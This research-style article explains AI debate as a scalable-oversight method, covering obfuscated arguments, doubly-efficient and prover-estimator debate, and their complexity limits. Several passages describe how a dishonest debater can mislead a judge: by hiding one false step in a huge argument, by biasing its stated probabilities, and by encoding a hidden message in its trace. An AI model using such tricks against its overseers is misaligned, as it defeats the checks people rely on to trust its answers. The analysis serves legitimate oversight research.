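# Limiting AI debate to arguments that can be checked efficiently, and the questions this leaves out

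## How AI debate works, and how an error nobody can find defeats it

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which one won. The judge does not need to be able to answer the question alone. The hope is that a false answer has a weak point, and that an opponent trained to win will find it and show it to the judge.

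AI debate is a method from scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to give accurate feedback to systems that outperform their supervisors. Developers commonly train a model by having people rate its outputs. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from one that merely looks good, but they may not be able to when the output is a very large software change or a long proof in unfamiliar mathematics.

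### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. That debater wins and the other loses. The system learns by playing against itself, much as Go programs have, and after training it can give its answer without a debate.

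Irving and colleagues give the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. The first debater replies that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of dispute to a point that the person can settle, without surveying everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. Irving and colleagues compared this to Go, where a novice cannot judge a professional's move but can see who has won once two strong players have finished the game.

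Much of the later theory uses a more regular version. One debater splits its claim into subclaims that together settle it, and this split is called a *decomposition*. The opponent picks a subclaim to dispute, the first debater splits that one, and so on until the remaining subclaim is small enough for the judge to decide. The number of subclaims in each split is the *width* of the decomposition, and the number of successive splits is its *depth*. With a width of 10 and a depth of 6, the full argument has a million subclaims at the bottom, and the judge looks at one of them.

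This saves the judge a great deal of time, provided that the opponent picks the right subclaim at every split. Irving and colleagues based the approach on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they left it to experiments to determine whether that holds in any particular setting.

### What debaters of unlimited power could settle

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, which gives a way to measure how much a judge gains from a debate. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer when given a *witness*, a proposed solution. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle,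 which can be painstaking to fill in but takes seconds to check. MA is like NP except that the checker may toss coins and has a small chance of error. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes.

Each of these classes contains the one before it. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that they differ at 96% in November 2026, after AI systems had proved a related conjecture.

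A judge who works alone and can do only quick computations can answer the questions in P. If one AI system supplies witnesses, the judge can reach NP. With two debaters, the test is whether the first can make a statement *x* such that the judge sides with it whatever reply *y* the second gives. In symbols, this is ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, where *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's verdict. Further rounds add further pairs of "there exists" and "for every". By a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be translated into a formula of this kind, with a number of rounds that grows only moderately with the size of the question. The debaters take turns filling in the formula's variables, and whichever side is right always has a winning reply. So for any problem in PSPACE, there is a quick judge under whom perfect play produces the correct answer.

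Irving and colleagues illustrated the result with counting primes. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are 26, and the rules require it to give a count for each half of the range. It answers 15 for the numbers below 50, which is correct, and 11 for the rest, where the true count is 10. The honest debater points to the upper half. The dishonest debater must now divide its 11 between 50–74 and 75–99, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. After at most seven halvings, one number remains, say 91, which the dishonest debater has counted as prime. The judge divides 91 by 7 and gets 13, which ends the debate. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, the same procedure takes 1,000 halvings, and the judge only has to do some addition and test one number.

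In general, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge can verify a computation by a circuit of *s* logic gates by inspecting at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of the question and the debate. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

At each halving, the honest debater has to know which of the two counts is false, so it has to count the primes itself. For numbers of up to *n* binary digits, the best method known to Irving and colleagues takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps, which is about 10³⁰ when *n* = 200. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it places no limit on these steps. Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy and did not expect practical learning algorithms to solve every problem in PSPACE.

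### A false argument with no findable error

When debaters have limited computing power, the honest one can know that its opponent's argument is wrong and still be unable to refute it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) introduced the term *obfuscated argument* for an argument that both debaters know is wrong but neither can find the error in. Its simplest example involves factoring large numbers, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) works out this example in terms of intervals.

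It relies on the fact that showing that a number is composite (not prime) is much easier than finding its factors. If *p* is an odd prime, then dividing 2 to the power *p* − 1 by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of this idea, quickly tests numbers hundreds of digits long, with a negligible chance of error. No known method finds the factors of such numbers at a comparable speed.

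Now suppose the dishonest debater claims that 91 is prime. It divides the possible factors into nine intervals, 2–10, 11–20 and so on up to 81–90, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Seven of these claims are true, but 2–10 contains 7 and 11–20 contains 13. Because 91 is small, the honest debater finds the 7 at once and wins. But suppose the number is RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number from cryptography that is the product of two secret primes. The honest debater can run the Miller–Rabin test and be sure that some interval contains a factor, but it doesn't know which. If it could pick an interval with a factor at every split, it would eventually narrow the range to a single factor and so factor the number. The dishonest debater only has to divide ranges into intervals, which takes almost no computation.

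The honest debater can then only guess which intervals are false. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) notes that at most two can be, however finely the dishonest debater divides the range. With 1,000 intervals, checking one at random exposes the lie 0.2% of the time, and checking 100 exposes it 19% of the time. With a million intervals, 100 checks succeed about once in 5,000 attempts. For an even chance of exposing the lie, the honest debater has to check nearly 30% of the intervals, however many there are. This is infeasible for RSA-2048, where there would be more than 10²⁹⁹ intervals even if the judge could examine a billion candidates at a time and the debaters considered only candidates up to the square root.

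The example assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the work did not break RSA-2048. A fast factoring method would invalidate the example, but the problem would remain, because errors can be hidden in ways that don't involve factoring.

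Barnes and Christiano gave an example of an argument with an error nobody can find, using only elementary logic. To defend a false conclusion *F*, the dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Together these claims yield *F*, but exactly one of them is false. If *A* is true, it cannot imply the false *F*. If *A* is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, with a new uncertain statement each time, which gives four claims of which exactly one is false. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 claims, only one of them false, and neither debater knows which. In ordinary language, the debater can do the same by repeatedly choosing subclaims that would probably be true if the answer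 were right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Barnes and Christiano judged that this would work for every physics problem people had been debating in their experiments.

### Which arguments a judge can still trust

Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that proving a primality test correct is far easier than factoring. The absence of a known error would then be good evidence for the proof but no evidence for the list of intervals. They worried more about cases where the honest debater has no such explanation, for instance because it recognises a bad line of argument only from having seen many examples.

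In those cases, one debater gives the judge a long argument, and the other objects that it must contain an error somewhere. If the judge accepts any argument unless the opponent can point to the flaw, obfuscated arguments win. If the bare objection is enough for the judge to reject an argument, a dishonest debater can defeat any long argument, including a correct one. Checking a random sample of steps hardly helps the judge tell a correct argument from a flawed one. If a million-step argument has one false step, a hundred randomly chosen steps will all pass inspection 99.99% of the time, compared with 100% for a correct argument.

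Barnes and Christiano concluded that, unless the debaters have some better way to find flaws, a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would have found a flaw had there been one. Two kinds of argument qualify. The first is small enough that the debaters can check most or all of its steps. But Barnes and Christiano pointed out that such an argument doesn't need an elaborate debate, because both sides could write out their arguments in full and have an automated checker go through them. The second kind is robust. Suppose that a conclusion can be wrong only if at least a quarter of its supporting subclaims are wrong. If the conclusion is wrong, sixteen random checks will find a false subclaim 99% of the time, whether there are a thousand subclaims or a million.

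Neither group includes arguments that are long and also depend on every step, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can be justified only by such arguments. In complexity theory terms, the class of problems that debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to MA.

One way forward they named was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate the flaws. Researchers have worked on four such restrictions. The first requires each side to write out its full argument as a *trace* of every step from question to answer, so that the opponent can read all of it and the judge need check only the step in dispute. The second limits debate to arguments that an honest debater can defend with a feasible amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) met this condition even against an opponent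 that uses exponentially more computation. The third, in the rules published in *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, February 2020), caps the number of successive splits and the length of each statement. The fourth accepts only *stable* arguments, in which a wrong conclusion would require many wrong subclaims. The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses this restriction, as does the protocol that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) developed from it.

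## Writing out every step so that the judge need check only one

Making a debater show all of its work is one way to stop it from hiding an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built *doubly-efficient debate* on this idea in 2023 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2024. The debate is doubly efficient because the judge does little work and the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

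The motivating case is legal drafting. Humans have to judge whether a clause means what it should, and small details matter. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the case of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws that gave him far more power than the legislators who passed them realised. Training a model to draft laws using ordinary human ratings would require expert lawyers to read every line of every training example.

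### One accusation and one check

The protocol starts from a fixed procedure for answering the question, which can be a set of instructions in ordinary language. Computer scientists would call it a program. Some of its steps are mechanical, and others are human-judgement queries, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. In the simplest version, people always give the same answer to the same query. The first debater claims that the program's output is "yes", and the opponent claims that it is "no". The debate then has three moves:

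1. The first debater carries out the program and writes down the result of every step. Where a step needs a human answer, it writes what it predicts a person would say.
2. The opponent names one step that it considers wrong, along with the earlier results that this step used.
3. The judge reads those results and redoes the step, putting at most one question to a person. If the step is right, the first debater wins. If not, the opponent wins.

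Only the judge's question needs an answer from a person. The debaters use their own predictions of human answers, since trained models already contain a good deal of information about how people judge things. The number of human answers needed per training debate therefore stays the same however long the computation gets. After training, no people take part in the debate, and users accept the first debater's output unless the opponent points out a flaw.

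The honest side always wins this game. If the correct answer is "yes", the honest debater writes the true trace, and every accusation against it fails. If the correct answer is "no", a dishonest first debater can reach "yes" only by writing at least one step that doesn't follow from the steps before it. The honest opponent runs the program and compares the two records. The first step where they differ must be wrong, because it relied only on correct steps.

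The list of intervals that defeats the honest debater on RSA-2048 would not count as a trace, because the judge cannot check a step such as "this interval contains no factor". The dishonest debater would have to write out every division up to the square root, about 10³⁰⁸ of them. Unlike random checking, the protocol can handle long arguments in which every step matters, as long as the debaters can write them out and the opponent can go through the whole record.

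By Theorem 5.3 of the paper, if the program takes *T* steps and a human-judgement query is at most *l* bits long, each honest debater needs O(*T* log *T*) time, the judge needs O(*l* log *T*) time, and the number of human-judgement queries is constant. The notation O(...) means "at most some fixed multiple of". The logarithms appear because the address of one of *T* steps takes log₂ *T* bits. Ignoring the fixed multiples, a program of a billion steps with queries of 10,000 bits, roughly a long paragraph of text, requires about 30 billion elementary operations from each debater, about 300,000 from the judge, and one answer from one person.

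The judge can save this much only by looking up individual entries without reading the rest, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call *cross-examination*. Cross-examination also lets the judge and the debaters question separate copies of a debater that cannot see each other's answers, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent. This is easy to do with language models by running the same model again without the earlier messages.

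Theorem 5.1 covers debates without cross-examination, where the judge reads everything the debaters write. A full trace would be too long, so the debaters use a halving protocol. The first debater claims that the program goes from its initial state to a final state of "yes" in *T* steps, where a state is the complete contents of the program's memory at one moment. It then writes down the state halfway through. The opponent says which half is false, and the first debater writes down the state at the midpoint of that half. They repeat this until the dispute is down to a single step, which the judge checks. A billion steps take about 30 rounds.

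The honest opponent can always tell which half to choose by running the program from the start of the disputed stretch to the midpoint. If it reaches a different state from the one the first debater wrote down, the first half is false. Otherwise, the second half is false. Since the stretch halves each time, the checking adds up to about one run of the program. The prime-counting game uses the same halving, but without this limit on the honest debater's work.

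The debaters' time is still O(*T* log *T*) and the number of human-judgement queries still constant, but the judge now needs O(*S* log *T*) time, where *S* is the size of the program's memory. With a memory of a million bits, the judge in the billion-step example reads about 30 million bits. In return, nobody has to store or look up entries in a billion-step record, although both debaters must still be able to compute it.

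Some blockchains already settle disputes about computations in a similar way. Ceresa and Sánchez's *Towards a Mechanization of Fraud Proof Games in Lean* describes how these systems treat a computation as valid unless somebody proves otherwise. A challenger and a defender play a game that ends in a proof of error small enough for the blockchain to check efficiently. These computations are purely mechanical, whereas a debate also has to deal with steps that only a person can judge.

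Such steps are also the reason for having an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explains that with a single AI system, the judge has to check every black-box answer if the output depends on all of them, and there may be a large number. The paper constructs protocols without an opponent for two special cases. In one, changing a small fraction of the answers leaves the output the same, and in the other, the answers follow a simple algebraic rule (a polynomial of low degree). *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also covers only computations that tolerate some wrong answers. Outside such cases, the opponent searches for wrong answers because the judge cannot check them all.

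### A review of studies on caffeine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan:

- Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
- Discard any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.
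- Combine the results with a random-effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ from study to study.
- Use meta-regression to look for features of the studies that explain the differences.

The plan is the program, and the existing literature is its input. If the search finds 2,000 studies, experts checking the review directly might have to judge each one for flaws before anyone looked at the statistics. In a debate, the first debater goes through all 2,000 and quotes the text behind each decision. The opponent may find that the first debater discarded a study for lacking a control group, although the study describes one. The judge reads the quoted passage and decides the debate on that point.

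Under these rules, the first debater loses if any step is wrong, even one that doesn't affect the conclusion, so an honest debater has to predict every human answer correctly. A debater that predicts each judgement with 99.9% accuracy would get all 2,000 right only about 14% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may give the debaters too much power in this respect, and they leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

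In this form of the example, the debaters cannot dispute the researcher's plan, so they must apply the six-week cut-off even if it is a poor one. In the second form, the researcher only asks whether caffeine improves learning and tells the system to produce a plan, justify it step by step and carry it out. The first debater now supplies the plan and its justification as a witness. The program checks that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then executes the plan. The opponent can therefore attack the cut-off, and the judge may have to decide whether the reason given for it is good enough.

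Theorem 7.1 covers NP problems whose checking procedure can include human judgements, provided people's answers are fixed. Given the witness, an honest debater needs O(*T*) time, where *T* is now the time it takes to check the witness, and the judge does the same amount of work as in Theorem 5.3. Theorem 7.2 gives the corresponding result for MA, where the answers can vary from person to person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these problems arguably the most important for safety, because they include the case where an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that it will work.

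Neither theorem counts the work of finding the witness, because both assume the honest debater has it from the start. In practice, a debater might be right that a sound plan exists, fail to find one, and lose. For the same reason, defeating one bad plan is no evidence that every plan would fail.

### When people disagree about a step

Reviewers often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent this by treating the answer to a query as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Developers already make a similar assumption when they train models on human ratings. Because a query no longer has a single correct answer that the trace can contain, the first debater states probabilities instead.

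The debaters build this trace one step at a time. Suppose the first debater says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a study. The debaters then draw a yes-or-no answer, with a 75% chance of "yes". Each picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part. If they pick 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43 and the result is 0.43. That is below 0.75, so "yes, there is a flaw" goes into the trace. As long as one of them picks at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a dishonest debater cannot control it.

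At any step, the opponent can stop the debate and object to the stated probability. The judge then puts that query to many people. If the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, the first debater wins; otherwise, the opponent wins. If the opponent never objects, the last entry in the trace decides the debate.

A poll cannot detect very small errors, and this gives a dishonest debater an opening. It could shift every probability by a tenth of a percentage point in its favour. Over a thousand steps, such shifts could add up to a completely different result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore admit only programs whose output is not too sensitive to small changes in the answers. They call a program *M* *K*-Lipschitz if, for every alternative set of answer probabilities *O*′,

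max over *x* of |P[*M* outputs 1 on *x* with *O*] − P[*M* outputs 1 on *x* with *O*′]| < *K* · max over *z* of |P[*O*(*z*) = 1] − P[*O*′(*z*) = 1]|.

Here *O* stands for people's actual answers, *x* for a question put to the program and *z* for a single human-judgement query. If the probability of each answer changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, the probability that the program outputs "yes" changes by less than *K* times 0.1 points.

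Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast two ways of summarising a survey. Suppose 1,000 people each have a definite answer, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. These errors change the expected share of "yes" answers by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if a program reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, a single wrong record reverses its output, and the program is right only 57% of the time. Its *K* is about 1,000, while a program that asks one randomly chosen person and repeats the answer has a *K* of about 1. At worst, *K* grows in proportion to the number of steps.

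Theorem 6.2 states that, for a *K*-Lipschitz program, the honest side wins at least three times in five. Holding about 130 debates and taking the majority answer gives 99% confidence in the result. An honest debater needs O(*K*²*T* log *T*) time, and the judge needs O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) time and O(*K*²) human-judgement queries. Polling people at every step would take on the order of *T* queries, so the protocol saves human effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. For the odd-or-even survey, *K*² is about a million, so asking all 1,000 people would take far fewer queries.

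The constant factor hidden in O(*K*²) is large. The printed protocol sets a precision parameter *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, and the judge collects 192*d*² ln 100 answers about the disputed step. At *K* = 1, *d* is 150, and the judge needs 19.9 million answers to a single query. The observed share must fall within 1/(4*d*), or 1/600, of the stated probability, so a claim of 75% passes only if the share is between about 74.8% and 75.2%. At *K* = 10, the judge needs about 2 billion answers.

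These figures come from a loose proof and do not predict how many answers a debate would need. The proof uses a simple bound on polling errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, gives the same guarantee with a sixth as many answers, about 3.3 million. The value of *d* is also larger than necessary. Irving (2023) explained in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* that the success probability of 3/5 matters only in that it exceeds 1/2. The printed proof still puts it above 1/2 with *d* = 10, which reduces the number of answers to about 88,000. Using Hoeffding's inequality as well reduces the number to about 15,000. That is still a very large poll for one step, and some of it is unavoidable because detecting an error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many answers.

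Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked Theorem 6.2 with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Lean version has different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust those over the printed ones, so the figure of 20 million applies only to the printed protocol. The Lean version also takes its random numbers from an outside source instead of from the debaters. According to the notes that accompany the code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version counts only oracle queries as time and leaves out memory use. It therefore confirms that the protocol favours the honest side but does not estimate the total computation.

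The debaters need the same precision. In the printed proof, the honest first debater's stated probabilities must be within 1/(8*d*) of the truth, which is 0.08 percentage points at *K* = 1. It achieves this by sampling its own predictions of human answers, about 80 million times per step in a million-step program. A model that can state probabilities directly could skip the sampling. But sampling its own predictions cannot correct a model's mistaken idea of what people think.

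The tolerance for small errors also leaves the first debater some freedom even when the verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, showed that a debater can use this freedom to pass on information unrelated to the question. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe while choosing its evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. In their mathematical version, the debater shifts every stated probability slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. Shifts smaller than 1/(16*d*), or 1/2,400 at *K* = 1, change its chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. But the information in the trace grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so with shifts of this size the message becomes readable after something like millions of uncertain steps.

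Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent also object to a steady shift in one direction over the last *W* steps. The smallest shift the opponent can reliably expose then falls to 1/(*d*√*W*), so 256 steps are enough to expose a shift of 1/(16*d*). However, the judge must then check a series of steps instead of one.

### Why the length of the trace is the bottleneck

When the answers are fixed, the judge reads very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) uses the same protocol of writing out a trace and disputing one entry to prove a bound of log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a computation by *s* logic gates. For a billion gates, the judge reads about 33 bits: 30 to learn which gate the opponent disputes, one for the output that the first debater claimed for that gate, and two for its inputs. The judge already knows the gate's type, so the last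 three bits are enough to tell whether the output is right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide it correctly. If the answer depends on every one of the *n* bits of the question, this number is at least log₂ *n*, which is about 20 for a million bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers this minimum by no more than three bits. They prove that for any problem that debate can decide with a reasonably quick judge, the judge needs to read only a fixed multiple of log *n* bits. To achieve this, one debater writes out the judge's own calculation of the verdict, gate by gate, after the original debate, and the other points to an error in it, so the judge need check only that gate.

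These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and count bits read rather than questions put to people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether the logarithmic bound holds for debaters with limited computing power, and how human-judgement queries would change it.

For a computation with a billion gates, the judge reads only 33 bits, but the first debater has to write down a billion gate values. For a trillion gates, the judge reads about 43 bits and the first debater writes a trillion values. Each doubling of the computation adds one bit to the judge's reading and doubles the trace, which one debater has to write and the other has to check. The length of the trace therefore becomes an obstacle long before the judge's time does.

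Doubly-efficient debate requires the debaters to produce a record of their reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time and care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement a key limitation. There has to be a record that is made of steps people can judge and is short enough to write out.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason to expect that such a trace exists. Human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations. The extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held assumption, says that an ordinary computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, meaning that the number of steps grows to at most some fixed power of the original. The trace can still be far too long to write out. If the AI system needs a million steps, a trace that needs the square of that has a trillion steps, and one that needs the cube has 10¹⁸.

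A model might, for example, have learned a quick rule of thumb from its entire training data, but a justification that people could follow would be about as long as the data. Irving expected later versions of the theory to represent such machine heuristics separately from human judgement. The debaters could avoid most of the writing by expanding only the disputed parts of the trace, but this would make obfuscated arguments possible again.

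## Requiring that the honest side can win at a feasible cost

Debaters can avoid writing out an enormous trace by expanding only the disputed parts of an argument, but the honest debater may then need too much computation to find an error. A protocol therefore needs to guarantee that the honest debater's work is feasible as well as the judge's, whereas the 2018 theorem limited only the judge's time.

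### What makes an honest strategy efficient

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined such a guarantee in their work on doubly-efficient debate. A protocol specifies a judge *V* and two honest strategies, *A* for arguing "yes" and *B* for arguing "no", both of which must run within a set time limit. It decides a class of questions if there are two numbers *c* > 1/2 > *s* such that:

- when the correct answer is "yes", *V* accepts with probability at least *c* if *A* plays against any opponent at all
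- when the correct answer is "no", *V* accepts with probability at most *s* if *B* plays against any opponent at all.

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side must be able to win in time polynomial in *n*, the length of the question, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. Polynomial time can still be infeasible. For a question of 1,000 bits, *n*² is a million steps, but *n*¹⁰ is 10³⁰.

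The honest strategy does not depend on the opponent's, and it wins more often than it loses on every question. Self-play training can therefore reward a computationally feasible honest strategy, although the definition doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

Whether the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation depends on the rules as well as the question. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 is prime. If the dishonest debater may divide the possible factors into intervals, the honest debater must find a factor, which is infeasible. If the rules instead require a trace of an agreed primality test, the honest debater needs about 2,000 squarings of 617-digit numbers, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

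### Finding an answer and defending it

A weaker requirement is that the honest debater can win with little computation once it has a witness. Suppose the question is whether the smaller prime factor of RSA-2048 ends in a 7. A debater that has the two primes can defend the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", with one multiplication, but without them it can defend neither answer, even though the rules are fair and the judge's task is easy.

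The theorems for doubly-efficient debate with a witness give this weaker guarantee. They fit cases where an AI system has produced a plan and people want to know whether to trust it. They are less useful for showing that no good plan exists, because a "no" answer often has no short witness.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this asymmetry by covering only questions whose correct answer has a checkable proof, whether that answer is "yes" or "no". The RSA-2048 question is one of these, since the same two primes prove whichever answer is correct.

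### Keeping pace with the opponent

Prover-estimator debate also differs in measuring the honest side's computation relative to its opponent's. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a larger reward for a larger error.

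The estimator doesn't have to find the false subclaim. If it can tell that one of 100 subclaims is false but not which one, it can give each a 99% chance of being true. A prover that can't identify the false one either will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

The version of July 2026, which corrects an error in the original theorem, bounds the cost of this strategy. For every prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average gain from wrong answers to at most η, using

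O(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η²)

operations, where *q* is the width of the decomposition and *d* its depth. Any of these operations may consist of running the prover's own strategy once.

The exponential factor appears because *q* subclaims can be true or false in 2^*q* combinations, and the estimator has to give a probability for each one. The proof starts with equal probabilities and corrects them whenever the prover could distinguish them from the truth. The number of corrections grows with 2^*q*, and each correction changes up to 2^*q* probabilities. The proof allows another factor of 2^*q* for writing out the full list of probabilities.

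The value of *q* · 2^(3*q*) is 1,536 for three subclaims per split, about 10.7 billion for ten, and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for twenty. Each extra subclaim multiplies it by more than eight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *q* to stay constant as questions get longer, and in practice *q* would have to be very small.

This requirement rules out some natural arguments. If a claim rests on what most of 99 published papers found, a single split into 99 subclaims gives a factor of about 10⁹¹. Splitting the papers into nested groups of three avoids this but can change the answer. For example, if four of nine papers support the claim and five oppose it, the four can form a two-to-one majority in two of the three groups, so the claim is accepted even though most papers oppose it.

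Narrow splits also make the argument deeper. The reward for honesty shrinks with each level, so η must shrink too, which raises the bound on computation. Consider an argument six levels deep in which every claim has three subclaims, any two of which are enough to establish it. It has 729 subclaims at the bottom. To guarantee that the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly, the theorem requires an η of about 1/1,700. Leaving out the unknown constant, the bound is then about 160 billion operations for each bit of the question. Checking all 729 subclaims would take far less computation. The bound may be loose, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much computation the estimator needs, but the theorem guarantees savings only for much larger arguments.

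The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its procedure cannot be run, because every correction requires knowing the true answers. Training would have to find the estimator in some other way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating it several times for each update to the prover. Commenting on the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Jacob Pfau raised the possibility that proving that small estimators exist is too weak a result to matter in practice.

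The comparison with the opponent also assumes that the two debaters know the same things. A prover that made a number by multiplying two secret primes knows which intervals contain a factor. An estimator without that information would give every interval the same probability, and the prover could pick out the errors. When asked about such cases, Irving replied that the debaters should be similar models and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's reasoning or context. The guarantee no longer holds if the prover is much stronger than the estimator or very different from it.

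The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 avoids both the exponential computation and the dependence on the opponent. In it, the opponent either objects that an argument is too sensitive to errors or draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that it can compute from the way the subclaims combine. Suppose the prover says that 66 of the 99 papers support its claim, when at most 49 do. At least 17 of the 66 subclaims must then be false, so a random draw has more than a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. The opponent can use this strategy against any prover, without a list of 2⁹⁹ combinations. However, the chance of catching the lie shrinks with every level. If the chance is a quarter at each level, it falls to about 1 in 4,096 over six levels, so the debate has to be repeated thousands of times.

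### Knowing the answer to every subclaim

An honest prover also has to know that its subclaims are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition *A-provable* with probability 1 − γ if a single strategy available to the prover is correct, for at least that share of questions, about the original question, every subclaim at every level, and every piece of evidence at the bottom.

This condition is demanding. The argument with 729 subclaims at the bottom has 1,092 in all, and the theorem's 95% guarantee requires that at most about one question in 1,700 contain any error. That is roughly one wrong answer in 1.9 million subclaims. The theorem therefore shows that training can reward a system for reporting what it already knows, but it has little bearing on a system that is only usually right.

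The condition cannot simply be dropped. In the same discussion, Irving explained that any problem can be re-encoded algebraically so that a lot of independent evidence supports its answer. Every argument would then look robust, but the debater might have no way to determine whether the new subclaims were true.

The argument eventually reaches questions where knowing the answer means knowing what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debate could still work if people answered some of these queries incorrectly. Barnes and Christiano had a related difficulty with human debaters. They published two honest arguments about physics, each already around 30 claims long though less than half expanded. The two sides' final claims were no further apart than about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought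 was probably unreasonable.

A debater could also be required to show that it can judge the kind of subclaim it relies on. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes letting the opponent set a test question to which it secretly knows the answer. In the factoring case, the opponent multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the first debater whether any of the intervals contains a factor of the product. If the copy says that none does, the opponent reveals a factor and wins.

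This works only if the opponent can produce test questions that look just like the real ones, which is not always possible. In a proof-of-work puzzle, like those Bitcoin uses, the task is to find an input that a scrambling function turns into an output with a required pattern. Making a realistic puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. The copy could also reply "I don't know". That would count against the debater only if the test was no harder than the original question, and the researchers had no useful definition of "no harder".

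### Why limited debaters reach MA but not PSPACE

With debaters of unlimited power, a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano argued that if the debaters are limited to P, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Debaters can find only those errors that a feasible amount of computation will locate.
2. A dishonest debater can build long arguments with a few errors that such computation will not locate.
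3. The judge cannot tell these arguments from correct arguments that are equally long.
4. The judge can therefore trust an argument only if random checking would have exposed an error.
5. A single checker with a source of random numbers could do that checking alone, given the argument as a witness. Problems that can be settled in this way make up MA.

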